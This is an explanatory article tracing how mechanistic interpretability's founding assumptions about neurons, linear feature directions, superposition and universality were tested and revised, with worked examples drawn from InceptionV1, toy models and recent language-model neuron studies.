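# How mechanistic interpretability revised its founding assumptions

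## The assumptions the field started from

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, are set by an automatic training process. Engineers design that process but do not choose the weights, so they can see every number in a network without knowing what any of them is for. Researchers in this field look for the variables a network computes between input and output, and for the connections between those variables. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to trying to recover readable source code from a compiled program.

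Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) recounts that he wanted to distinguish the work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output. The first studies were of image classifiers. Olah's group turned to language models in 2021, but another research community had already been asking similar questions about them since about 2016.

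Early mechanistic interpretability relied on five main assumptions about how networks store information: that single neurons carry single meanings, that features are directions, that networks store more features than they have dimensions, that some coordinate systems are arbitrary, and that different networks learn the same features. Nobody had proved any of them, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) still describes the field's core assumptions as often implicit and needing to be stated formally.

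### Layers, directions and axes

A network computes in layers. Each unit in a typical layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The unit's output is called its activation.

In a layer with three units, one photograph might produce the activations (2, 0, 1) and another (0, 3, 1). Each list is a vector, which means it is a point in three-dimensional space or, equivalently, an arrow from the origin to that point. The space of all such vectors is the layer's activation space, and each input to the network gives one vector in it. Real layers have thousands of units, but the arithmetic is the same.

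A neuron is one coordinate of this space. The first neuron has the value 2 for the first photograph and 0 for the second. A direction is a fixed recipe for mixing the coordinates, for example (0.6, 0, 0.8). To read a vector along that direction, multiply the matching entries and add them up:

- first photograph: 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0
- second photograph: 0.6 × 0 + 0 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

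If this number were high for photographs of dogs and low for everything else, the direction would be a candidate for a "dog" feature, even if no single unit tracked dogs. A neuron is the special case of a direction in which every other unit has zero weight, so the first neuron is the direction (1, 0, 0). "Feature" here loosely means a property of the input that the network represents and uses. To test whether the network uses it, researchers raise or lower the activations along the direction and check whether the output changes as predicted.

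Suppose the layer also represents a second feature, "car", along (0, 0.6, 0.8). When a car is present at strength 1 and nothing else is, the layer holds exactly (0, 0.6, 0.8), and the reading along the dog direction is 0.64 even though the picture contains no dog. This false signal is called interference. Two features avoid it only if their directions are perpendicular, and a three-unit layer can hold at most three mutually perpendicular directions.

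A basis is a choice of axes for the space. One basis has an axis for each unit, and whether those axes are special depends on what the network does with the numbers. ReLU acts on each axis separately, so it turns (1, −1, 0) into (1, 0, 0). If the first two axes were rotated by 45 degrees, the same arrow would have the coordinates (1.41, 0, 0), and applying ReLU to those would leave it unchanged. Because the result depends on the axes, researchers call the basis given by the units privileged.

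The residual stream is the standard example of a space without one. It belongs to the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, which alternates two kinds of block: attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and the multilayer perceptron or MLP, which transforms the information at each position. Every block takes its input from a running vector and adds its output back to it. After layer ℓ the stream is

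h<sub>ℓ</sub> = h<sub>0</sub> + the sum of all attention and MLP outputs up to layer ℓ,

where h<sub>0</sub> is the vector for the original piece of text. No nonlinear function acts on the stream coordinate by coordinate, and each block starts and ends with a linear map. Elhage and colleagues concluded that one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and leave the model's behaviour exactly as it was. (They set aside a normalisation step, most of which one can fold into the neighbouring matrices.) On this argument the individual coordinates of the stream mean nothing in particular.

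The same paper points out that the neurons communicating through the stream far outnumber its dimensions. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers therefore have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the later layers, which depend on the information it carries.

### Three speculative claims

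The field's founding statement came before any of this work on transformers. In March 2020 Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, drew on years of close study of InceptionV1, an image classifier, to make three claims about neural networks in general:

1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
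2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand rigorously. A circuit is a part of the network consisting of some features and the weighted links between them, often fewer than a dozen features.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. This is the universality claim.

The first claim allows for more than single neurons, because "Zoom In" defines a direction as any linear combination of the neurons in a layer. Even so, the essay says that talking about individual neurons is often most helpful and that the typical neuron is understandable. Its main example is a family of neurons that detect curves at different angles. It also reports polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, and calls them a major challenge to the programme. The assumption about single neurons was therefore closer to a working habit with a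 known exception, and the essay did not include it among its three claims.

Olah and colleagues called all three claims speculative, and meant them both as statements of fact and as advice about how to study networks. They used an example from history to explain why they stated the claims so boldly. In 1839 Theodor Schwann claimed that the cell is the unit of structure in living things, that it is both a distinct entity and a building block of organisms, and that cells form much as crystals do. Biologists kept the first two claims, but the third was, in the essay's words, "horribly wrong". Olah and colleagues concluded that a strong claim is worth stating even if it may turn out false, because others can then check it. They thought circuits were well suited to this, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights.

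They also thought that interpretability resembled what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic field, one whose members do not agree on what they are studying, which methods to use or how to judge a result. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) still applied the label, citing the difficulty of defining a feature as a symptom. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025) argued that the field had always had a paradigm, inherited from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older tradition of modelling the mind with artificial neural networks. Researchers in those fields had been familiar with distributed representations and linearly superimposed representations decades earlier. In Sharkey's history, a first wave of research ran into trouble over polysemantic neurons, researchers in a second wave explained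 these neurons by superposition, and by 2025 the second wave was in a crisis of its own.

Part of this dispute is about the meaning of "pre-paradigmatic". In the discussion under the post, Adam Shai suggested that people who use the term mostly mean that the field has no good paradigm yet, and Sharkey conceded that whether the field is pre-paradigmatic depends on which neighbouring discipline one compares it with. The two positions are closer in substance than the titles suggest, since Sharkey also lists the lack of a definition of "feature" among the field's unsolved problems.

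### Four properties, from weak to strict

Two years after *Zoom In*, Olah, by then at Anthropic, and a new group of co-authors published *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022). The paper broke the idea of "features as directions" into four properties that a network's representations might have, each stricter than the one before.

**Decomposability** is the assumption that activations can be described in terms of features whose meaning does not depend on the values of other features. The paper describes this as the most important of the four assumptions because it lets a person reason about one part of a model without holding the rest in mind.

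**Linearity.** Each feature i has its own direction W<sub>i</sub>. When several features are present with strengths x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> and so on, the activation vector is x<sub>1</sub>W<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>W<sub>2</sub> + … . Only the step from feature strengths to activations has to be linear, so a feature such as "contains a dog" can still be a very complicated function of the pixels.

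A representation is **free of superposition** if no feature direction is a linear combination of the others. Equivalently, if the feature directions are the columns of a matrix W, then WᵀW, the table of dot products between all pairs of directions, is invertible. This is impossible when there are more features than dimensions.

**Alignment with the basis.** Every feature direction is a single neuron, such as (1, 0, 0). This requires a privileged basis.

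Elhage and colleagues expected the first two properties to be widespread and the last two to hold only sometimes, a more cautious view than the field held in 2020. The neuron had been the most convenient thing to study, but researchers could now rely on it as a unit of study only in special cases.

The third property is easy to misread because authors use "superposition" in two ways. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) counts any two overlapping features as being in superposition. More commonly, the term refers to the number of features. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a recent survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), states the superposition hypothesis as the claim that a model encodes far more features than it has dimensions. The dog and car directions above overlap by 0.64, so they are in superposition in the first sense. But there are only two of them in a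 space of three dimensions, and the table of their dot products is invertible, so they are not in superposition by the 2022 definition.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng's *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* separates two claims within the linearity assumption, that a network writes features into its activations linearly and that they can be read out linearly. Features stored as directions can be read out linearly when there are few of them, but when many overlap, a weighted sum of the activations may not recover each one cleanly.

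None of this defines a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first, "any function of the input", includes arbitrary mixtures such as cat-plus-car. The second, "any property that humans understand", excludes anything a network might discover before people do. They settled loosely on the third, "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron", and admitted that it was slightly circular. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts a concept and has a causal effect on how the model expresses it. This definition covers directions and could also cover curved surfaces.

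### How the assumptions depend on one another

All five assumptions presuppose that a network's activations can be decomposed into parts with stable meanings. Without such parts, a neuron or a direction would have nothing to represent.

The assumption about neurons depends on the one about axes. Asking what a single neuron means makes sense only where the basis is privileged, as it is inside an MLP. If the residual stream's axes really are arbitrary, its first coordinate is no more likely to have a meaning than a random direction. Even in a privileged basis, a neuron may not correspond to a single feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes two opposing pressures. The nonlinear activation function encourages features to align with neurons, but representing more features than there are neurons pushes them out of alignment.

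Superposition in turn depends on linearity. Comparing the number of features with the number of dimensions is informative because each feature is assumed to occupy a direction. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) states that a model that linearly represents more concepts than it has dimensions must encode them in superposition. Evidence that important features are not directions would therefore weaken the case for superposition as well, at least in its usual form.

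Superposition implies that at least some neurons are polysemantic. People have often reasoned as if polysemantic neurons also imply superposition, but they don't. For example, in a space with three coordinates that can be negative, as they can in the residual stream, one feature could lie along (0.6, 0, 0.8) and another along (0.8, 0, −0.6). Their dot product is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the features do not interfere, and with a dimension to spare, there is no superposition. Yet the first coordinate rises with both features, so it would look polysemantic on its own, because the features don't line up with the coordinate axes.

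Universality is somewhat separate from the other four assumptions, which could all hold in every network even if each network learned different features. Olah and colleagues said that universality was the one claim whose failure would not be completely fatal to their research. If it held in the strongest sense, they imagined a periodic table of visual features that applied to all models. If it mostly failed, researchers would have to focus on a few especially important models and hope that these did not change every year. The separation is not complete, though, because the 2022 working definition of a feature relies on large networks reliably giving a neuron to the same properties, which is already a form of universality.

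### True of some, true of all, or taken for granted

Much of the disagreement about these assumptions comes from people holding stronger or weaker versions of them. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes two versions of the linearity assumption. The weak version holds that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, and the strong version holds that all or nearly all of them are. Smith thought the evidence for the weak version was considerable but the strong version was much more speculative, and warned that finding more linear features does little to confirm the strong version.

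The essay also describes a third way of holding an assumption, which is to build it into a method. Few researchers might defend the strong form if they saw it written out, but a research plan can need it all the same. One such plan is to list every feature in a model and check whether each is safe. A dangerous feature that was not a direction would never get onto a list of directions. The same three strengths apply to the other assumptions:

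| Assumption | True of some | True in general | Taken for granted by a method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neurons carry single meanings | Some neurons respond to one property | Every neuron does | Labelling a neuron by the inputs that activate it most |
| Features are directions | Many features are | All features are | Searching only for directions |
| Networks store more features than dimensions | Some layers of some networks do | Large networks do so throughout | Fitting a list of directions longer than the number of dimensions |
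| The residual stream's axes are arbitrary | One can rotate the stream without changing the model | No coordinate of a trained model stands out | Ignoring individual coordinates |
| Different networks learn the same features | Some features recur | All important ones do | Studying one model and generalising to others |

One well-studied case can establish an entry in the first column, and one solid counterexample can refute an entry in the second. Entries in the third column are harder to test, because a method will usually return something whether or not its premise is true. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild activations as sums of a few directions from a long list, are an example. As Barez and colleagues note, methods of this family can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so finding such features does not show that superposition was there.

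Researchers who rely on these methods have sometimes acknowledged that the assumptions behind them need more testing. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), an Anthropic paper first published in 2024, applied sparse autoencoders, the largest with a list of 34 million directions, to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The paper calls the case for features and superposition as a useful theory fairly persuasive, but says the theory "still isn't that tested". It also says it is quite plausible that some features are higher-dimensional shapes, which a list of separate directions would at best break into pieces.

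## Whether single neurons carry single meanings

The best early evidence that one neuron can have one meaning came from the image classifier InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues studied a family of neurons in one of its early layers and concluded that they detect curves. Curve detectors interested them partly because their existence was open to dispute. Most researchers accepted that networks contain edge detectors, but many doubted reports of neurons for ears or faces, and curves fall in between.

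### Seven arguments about curves

Each neuron in the family responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each prefers one angle, and together they cover the full circle. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments for this reading. Four of them compare the neurons' activations with images:

1. An optimiser altered an image step by step to make a neuron fire as strongly as possible, and the result was reliably a picture of curves. Everything in such a picture is there because it raised the activation. This rules out the possibility that curves merely tend to appear alongside the real cause.
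2. The photographs that made each neuron fire most strongly contained curves at the expected angle, and those that made it fire moderately contained imperfect curves or curves at a slightly different angle. So the optimised pictures are not oddities with no bearing on real photographs, and a second common trigger is unlikely.
3. The researchers drew artificial curves and varied their angle, curvature and background. The neurons fired only near their preferred angle, and did not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. This rules out a detector for lines in general, or for the objects and backgrounds that come with curves in photographs.
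4. When they rotated a photograph that activated one neuron, that neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next angle started. This rules out a set of neurons that detect different things which all happen to be curved.

The other three use the weights:

5. The curve detectors get most of their input from simpler line and curve detectors in earlier layers. The weights from an early detector with a similar angle are positive at each point along the curve, and early detectors with the opposite angle inhibit the neuron. Nothing in the weights suggested a second major cause of firing, although many small weights remained unexplained.
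6. The later neurons that draw on the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature. The network therefore uses the curve information, which rules out a mere by-product.
7. The researchers set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their own account of how it works, and the copy behaved much like the original. This rules out an account that sounds plausible but leaves out something essential.

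Even together, the seven arguments don't rule out that a curve detector sometimes fires for something other than a curve. Optimising for the strongest trigger can miss weaker ones. A collection of photographs contains only what people photographed, and artificial images test only the alternatives someone thought of. The unexplained small weights could also add up on an unusual input. Olah and colleagues accepted this and concluded only that any other triggers must be rare or activate the neurons more weakly.

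The seven arguments are also harder to apply to more abstract features. Researchers can adapt all of them to "high-low frequency" neurons, which respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth texture on the other, and so help find the edge of an object against a blurred background. For a neuron that detects dog heads from any side, making artificial examples requires a three-dimensional model of a dog, and some of the other tests are similarly laborious. Researchers have examined few neurons as thoroughly as the curve detectors.

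### A neuron for cats and cars

The same essay contains the best-known counterexample, neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1, which fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues considered whether these shared a subtle visual property but rejected the idea, because images optimised to activate the neuron showed cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately.

Neurons with several unrelated meanings make circuits hard to read. Suppose neuron A has five meanings, including car fronts and cat faces, and feeds into neuron B, which has five of its own, including vehicles. A single weight, say 0.8, connects them and applies to all 25 pairings of a meaning of A with a meaning of B. The weight may be positive because car fronts are evidence for vehicles, but it then also makes cat faces count as evidence for vehicles, and other neurons may have to cancel that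 effect. Someone who looks only at the weight cannot tell which pairings the network relies on and which are side effects. If each neuron had a single meaning, there would be only one pairing, and the weight could be read directly as "car fronts support vehicles".

Olah and colleagues suspected that superposition causes some neurons to have several meanings. They hoped either to "unfold" a trained network into pure features or to train networks whose neurons have single meanings from the start.

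### What happened in language models

A quick way to label a neuron is to look only at the inputs that activate it most. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that this can mislead in BERT, an early transformer language model. The sentences that most activated a neuron in one collection of text seemed to share a single clear theme, but the top sentences from a different collection suggested a different theme for the same neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues called this effect an "interpretability illusion". Any one collection covers a narrow range of English, so a neuron with a complicated response can look simple within it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, count this finding among the reasons interpretability researchers moved away from neurons.

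In 2022 Nelson Elhage and others at Anthropic tried to train cleaner neurons by changing the activation function. Their Softmax Linear Unit, or SoLU, replaces the input x<sub>i</sub> of each neuron with

x<sub>i</sub> · e<sup>x<sub>i</sub></sup> / (e<sup>x<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>x<sub>2</sub></sup> + …),

where the sum runs over all neurons in the layer. This makes neurons compete. A layer with the inputs (3, 1, 1, 0) gives roughly (2.27, 0.10, 0.10, 0), so the strongest neuron keeps most of its value and the others nearly vanish. The inputs (1, 1, 1, 1) give only 0.25 each. A feature spread evenly over many neurons therefore loses most of its strength, which encourages the network to give it a neuron of its own.

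A person could quickly form a clear hypothesis about 60% of MLP neurons, up from 35%, and the models performed about as well as before. However, the change may also have made other features harder to detect, making the remaining hard-to-interpret neurons even harder to interpret.

OpenAI automated the labelling of neurons in 2023. GPT-4 read passages on which a GPT-2 neuron fired and wrote a short explanation. It then used only that explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each word of other passages, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations. Nick Cammarata, who started the project and co-wrote the 2020 essay, writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. In an Anthropic study of a small one-layer model, also from 2023, a person rated neurons from 0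 to 14. Cammarata reports that the median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

The 35% and the 1.7% measure different things. Forming a hypothesis about a neuron is much easier than predicting its activation word by word, and a low prediction score can result from a poor explanation as well as from a neuron with no single clear meaning. Some neurons in language models are clearly specialised. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) lists work that found units for punctuation, sentiment, singular and plural agreement, and particular natural or programming languages.

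Still, many researchers came to treat neurons with several meanings as the normal case. The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues presents them that way. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system that starts from this premise and uses several AI agents to break a neuron's behaviour into components, each with its own description. The system scored better than methods that write a single explanation in one pass.

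### Neurons as steps in a computation

Neurons could be usable units for tracing how a network computes something even if each neuron doesn't have a single meaning. For example, a neuron could respond to both plural nouns and chemical names. On sentences without chemical names, it would still behave as a plural detector, and one could trace its part in choosing a verb. Most of the evidence up to 2023 concerned whether neurons have single meanings, but researchers usually took it as a reason to give up on neurons for tracing too.

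*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the claim about tracing directly. The main task was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 458,752 MLP neurons. The model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and "is" to "are" after "The parent". Harder versions put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The measure m is the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms.

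The researchers used 300 such pairs per version of the task to estimate how much each neuron contributed to m. They kept the top neurons as the circuit C and replaced every other neuron's activation with its average. Then they measured, on 40 new pairs,

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)],

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with everything averaged out. If m were 4.0 for the whole model, 0 with everything averaged out and 3.8 for the circuit, faithfulness would be 0.95. A companion measure, completeness, does the reverse: it averages out the circuit and keeps the rest. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, since the rest of the model should then have no preference left.

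About 200 neurons, counted separately at each position in the sentence, came close to perfect on both measures. This circuit is as compact as those built from the entries of a sparse autoencoder. Earlier comparisons were less favourable to neurons, and Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to two choices.

Earlier work measured "neurons" at the output of the MLP, after a matrix has mixed the activations together. That output has no privileged basis, so there is little reason to expect its individual coordinates to mean anything. When Arora and colleagues measured the activations before the mixing step, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They also used a better method to estimate each neuron's contribution. It holds the network's nonlinear parts fixed while working backwards from the output, and it needs one backward pass instead of ten. Some of the earlier case against neurons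 therefore depended on measuring the wrong coordinates.

Subject-verb agreement is a simple task, so finding a small circuit for it is little evidence about reasoning. The researchers also studied questions about the capital of the state containing a given city. They found small sets of neurons that encode the intermediate steps, such as from city to state, and changing those neurons' activations changed the answer. These results could hold even if the neurons did different jobs in other kinds of text.

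Gao and colleagues at OpenAI returned to the idea of training cleaner networks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained language models much like GPT-2 but forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few dozen connections. This addresses the 25-pairings problem because a neuron with few connections leaves fewer pairings to untangle. For each of several simple hand-made tasks, they removed everything the model did not need and examined what was left. The remaining neurons often corresponded to natural concepts and had few enough connections for a person to follow.

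*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that sparser weights make models more interpretable but less capable, though larger models improve the trade-off. The team did not expect to train frontier models this way, but hoped to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size. An outside replication found signs that the trimmed circuits do not always work the way the full model does. A search for the smallest set of parts that can do a task may find a shortcut that the full model never used. The result shows that researchers can build a network with clean neurons, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary networks.

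*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares two ways of explaining AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. One uses neurons, and the other uses principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The explanations based on neurons accounted for less of the network's behaviour and were harder to understand.

### The case for clean neurons

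In October 2026 Cammarata argued that most neurons do have one job and that the field had misread its own classic examples. On this account, the late layers of InceptionV1 looked chaotic because of flaws in its architecture, and weak visualisation tools made the problem look worse. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easily interpretable. Cammarata puts the share at 99 to 100% after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data.

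The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) describes the new reading of the cat and car neuron, which is that it detects a V shape cats and cars share. This contradicts the 2020 essay, which Cammarata helped to write and which ruled out a shared feature. The artificial-image test used on the curve detectors would give direct evidence about this reading, since a V detector should fire for V shapes that belong to neither a cat nor a car. The new reading would also have to explain why the neuron fires for cat legs.

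For language models, Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The audits count the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation separately, as two "poles". Roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata explains many apparent cases of unrelated meanings by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron develops new responses from old ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The combination might well seem arbitrary to someone who saw only the trained neuron.

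The 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges this and calls the essay a working hypothesis. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which one rater might call a single theme and another might call three. Almost any two topics can be linked by a chain of associations, so a generous rater will find few unrelated meanings. This is a reason to prefer tests that do not depend on a rater's judgment of which topics are related.

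The same news report gives two critical reactions to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that it misleads the public about the state of the field, and estimated that less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings are understood by anyone.

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many MLP blocks, or "experts". They classified neurons by the computations they take part in and treated the similarity of the texts that activate them as secondary. For each neuron they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into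 "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some were polysemantic, such as one that is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes, so even this paper rejects the assumption that every neuron has a single meaning.

To test how much the model depends on weak activations, they also set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts to zero on each pass, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Finally, AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and another model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the comparison passages were random text. This is a fairly easy test, because most random passages are unrelated to a given neuron's topic.

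A harder test switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values a model predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The descriptions work best when the neuron fires most strongly, but the seven curve arguments did not rule out other meanings among the weaker activations.

The figures for weak activations come from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post on a pseudonymous research blog, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model must keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed for each token, or piece of text, rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as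 many neurons. The number also rose with size in the three other families of models that don't use a mixture-of-experts design. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the share kept was about 18% when the count included an always-active block that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched.

These results are compatible with each neuron having a short description. But they mean that a full account of what a large model does with one word may involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each has a single clear meaning.

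Shone and Dunlap asked what a neuron does rather than what makes it fire. Every time an MLP neuron fires, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, so its possible effects are much more limited than its triggers. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Both times it pushes the model towards the word "John", although its triggers make it look polysemantic. The automatic description of those triggers does not mention "John".

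A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Contributing one concept at a time is an easier standard to meet than having one meaning, because a neuron can still fire for unrelated reasons in different cases. It may be the more useful standard for predicting how a neuron will affect the output.

Shone and Dunlap's follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), looked at practical use. The neurons they picked generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

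## Superposition as an explanation, and its corrections

Olah and colleagues proposed superposition in 2020 partly because of how InceptionV1 represents cars. One neuron in a mid-to-late layer responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom, and the researchers considered it a clean car detector. The weights to the next layer spread the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, so that layer has no equivalent car detector.

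InceptionV1 had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them in the same neurons. Olah and colleagues therefore suspected that the mixing was useful because it saved neurons, and not a sign that the network could not easily distinguish the two. Few photographs contain both a car and a dog, so later layers can usually identify which one is present from the pattern across several neurons, and the network doesn't need a separate car neuron.

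This circuit is good evidence that networks sometimes mix features they have already separated. It is weaker evidence that the layer holds more features than it has dimensions, because nobody had a complete list of its features.

### A network with known features

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues avoided the counting problem by training small networks on features they had made up. Each input is a list x of n numbers, one for the strength of each feature. Feature i is absent (x<sub>i</sub> = 0) with probability S, the sparsity. Otherwise its strength is a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the list into a layer with only m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then rebuild it:

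h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction W<sub>i</sub> that stores feature i. Multiplying by Wᵀ reads the small layer along each of these directions. The list b contains constants, called biases, that shift the readings before the ReLU sets any negative ones to zero. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the loss

L = Σ<sub>x</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> I<sub>i</sub> (x<sub>i</sub> − x′<sub>i</sub>)²,

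where the first sum runs over the training inputs and the importance I<sub>i</sub> sets how much an error on feature i counts.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same network without the ReLU. This linear version stores only the m most important features, however sparse the features are. In a linear network, the benefit of reconstructing an extra feature never outweighs the interference from storing it.

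The ReLU changes this. In one experiment with 20 features and five dimensions, each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always present, the network stored five, as the linear one did. As the features became sparser it stored more, at first by putting less important features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

Two features stored in opposite directions don't interfere as long as only one is active. The other gets a negative reading, which the ReLU turns into zero. A negative bias can also push small positive interference below zero, so that the ReLU removes it. Both methods work best when only one feature is active at a time, which is usually the case when features are sparse.

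### Five features in two dimensions

Suppose five equally important features share a layer with two dimensions. Place their directions at the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart, each with a squared length of 1.447, and set every bias to −0.447. Each feature then has a dot product of 1.447 with itself, 0.447 with each of its two neighbours (1.447 × cos 72°) and −1.171 with each of the other two (1.447 × cos 144°). When features are present at strength 1, the outputs are as follows:

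| Active features | Their readings | Other readings | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | 1.447 − 0.447 = 1 | all 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.447 + 0.447 − 0.447 = 1.447 each | all 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 1.447 − 1.171 − 0.447 = −0.171, so 0 each | feature 2 reads 0.447 + 0.447 − 0.447 = 0.447 | 2.2 |

The network reconstructs a single active feature perfectly. When two neighbouring features are active, it outputs both too strongly. When two non-neighbouring features are active, both disappear from the output and the inactive feature between them appears instead.

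The pentagon is worth using when features rarely occur together. The alternative is to give two features an axis each and output a constant guess for the other three. If each feature is present 5% of the time, always at strength 1, the pentagon's average squared error is about 0.03, against 0.14 for the alternative. If each is present half the time, most inputs contain several features, and the pentagon's error rises to 1.5, against 0.75 for the alternative.

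Trained networks followed the same pattern. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network represented only the two most important ones. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon.

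The hand-built pentagon reconstructs features perfectly only at full strength, because the bias also reduces the output for weaker ones. A lone feature at strength 0.5 comes out as 0.28.

### Abrupt changes

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can store only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions. If it stores both, it loses inputs that contain both, because the two features cancel out. Elhage and colleagues varied the importance of the second feature and the sparsity of both, and found that the trained networks tended to switch abruptly between these options. They called this a phase change. They could also calculate the loss of each option, and the best option changes suddenly where two of these losses cross.

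"Toy Models of Superposition" included comments from three outside groups that had reproduced some of the basic results, and two of the groups found complications. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, leaving out the biases, and found that one of the transitions is gradual. He also found a fourth option, in which the two features share almost the same direction. It appears when both features are common and important. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the boundaries between the options look quite different with other activation functions. The basic effect therefore looks robust, but its exact conditions depend on the details of the network.

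In larger versions of the toy model, such as one with 400 features in 30 dimensions, the features formed pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that this geometry was at least partly a quirk of the toy model.

### Absolute values with too few neurons

Storing features is of little use to a network unless it can also compute with them. To test whether it can, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 hidden neurons to output the absolute value of each of 100 features, whose strengths now ranged from −1 to 1. The obvious method needs two neurons for each feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons would cover only 20 features.

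When the features were common, each neuron served a single feature. When each feature was present 10% of the time, a few neurons mixed features slightly, and at 0.1% every neuron mixed them heavily. At 0.1%, the network computed approximate absolute values for more features than it had neurons.

At intermediate levels, many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for several minor ones. Such a neuron appears to represent a single feature to anyone who examines only its strongest activations. Researchers had already seen the same thing in language models.

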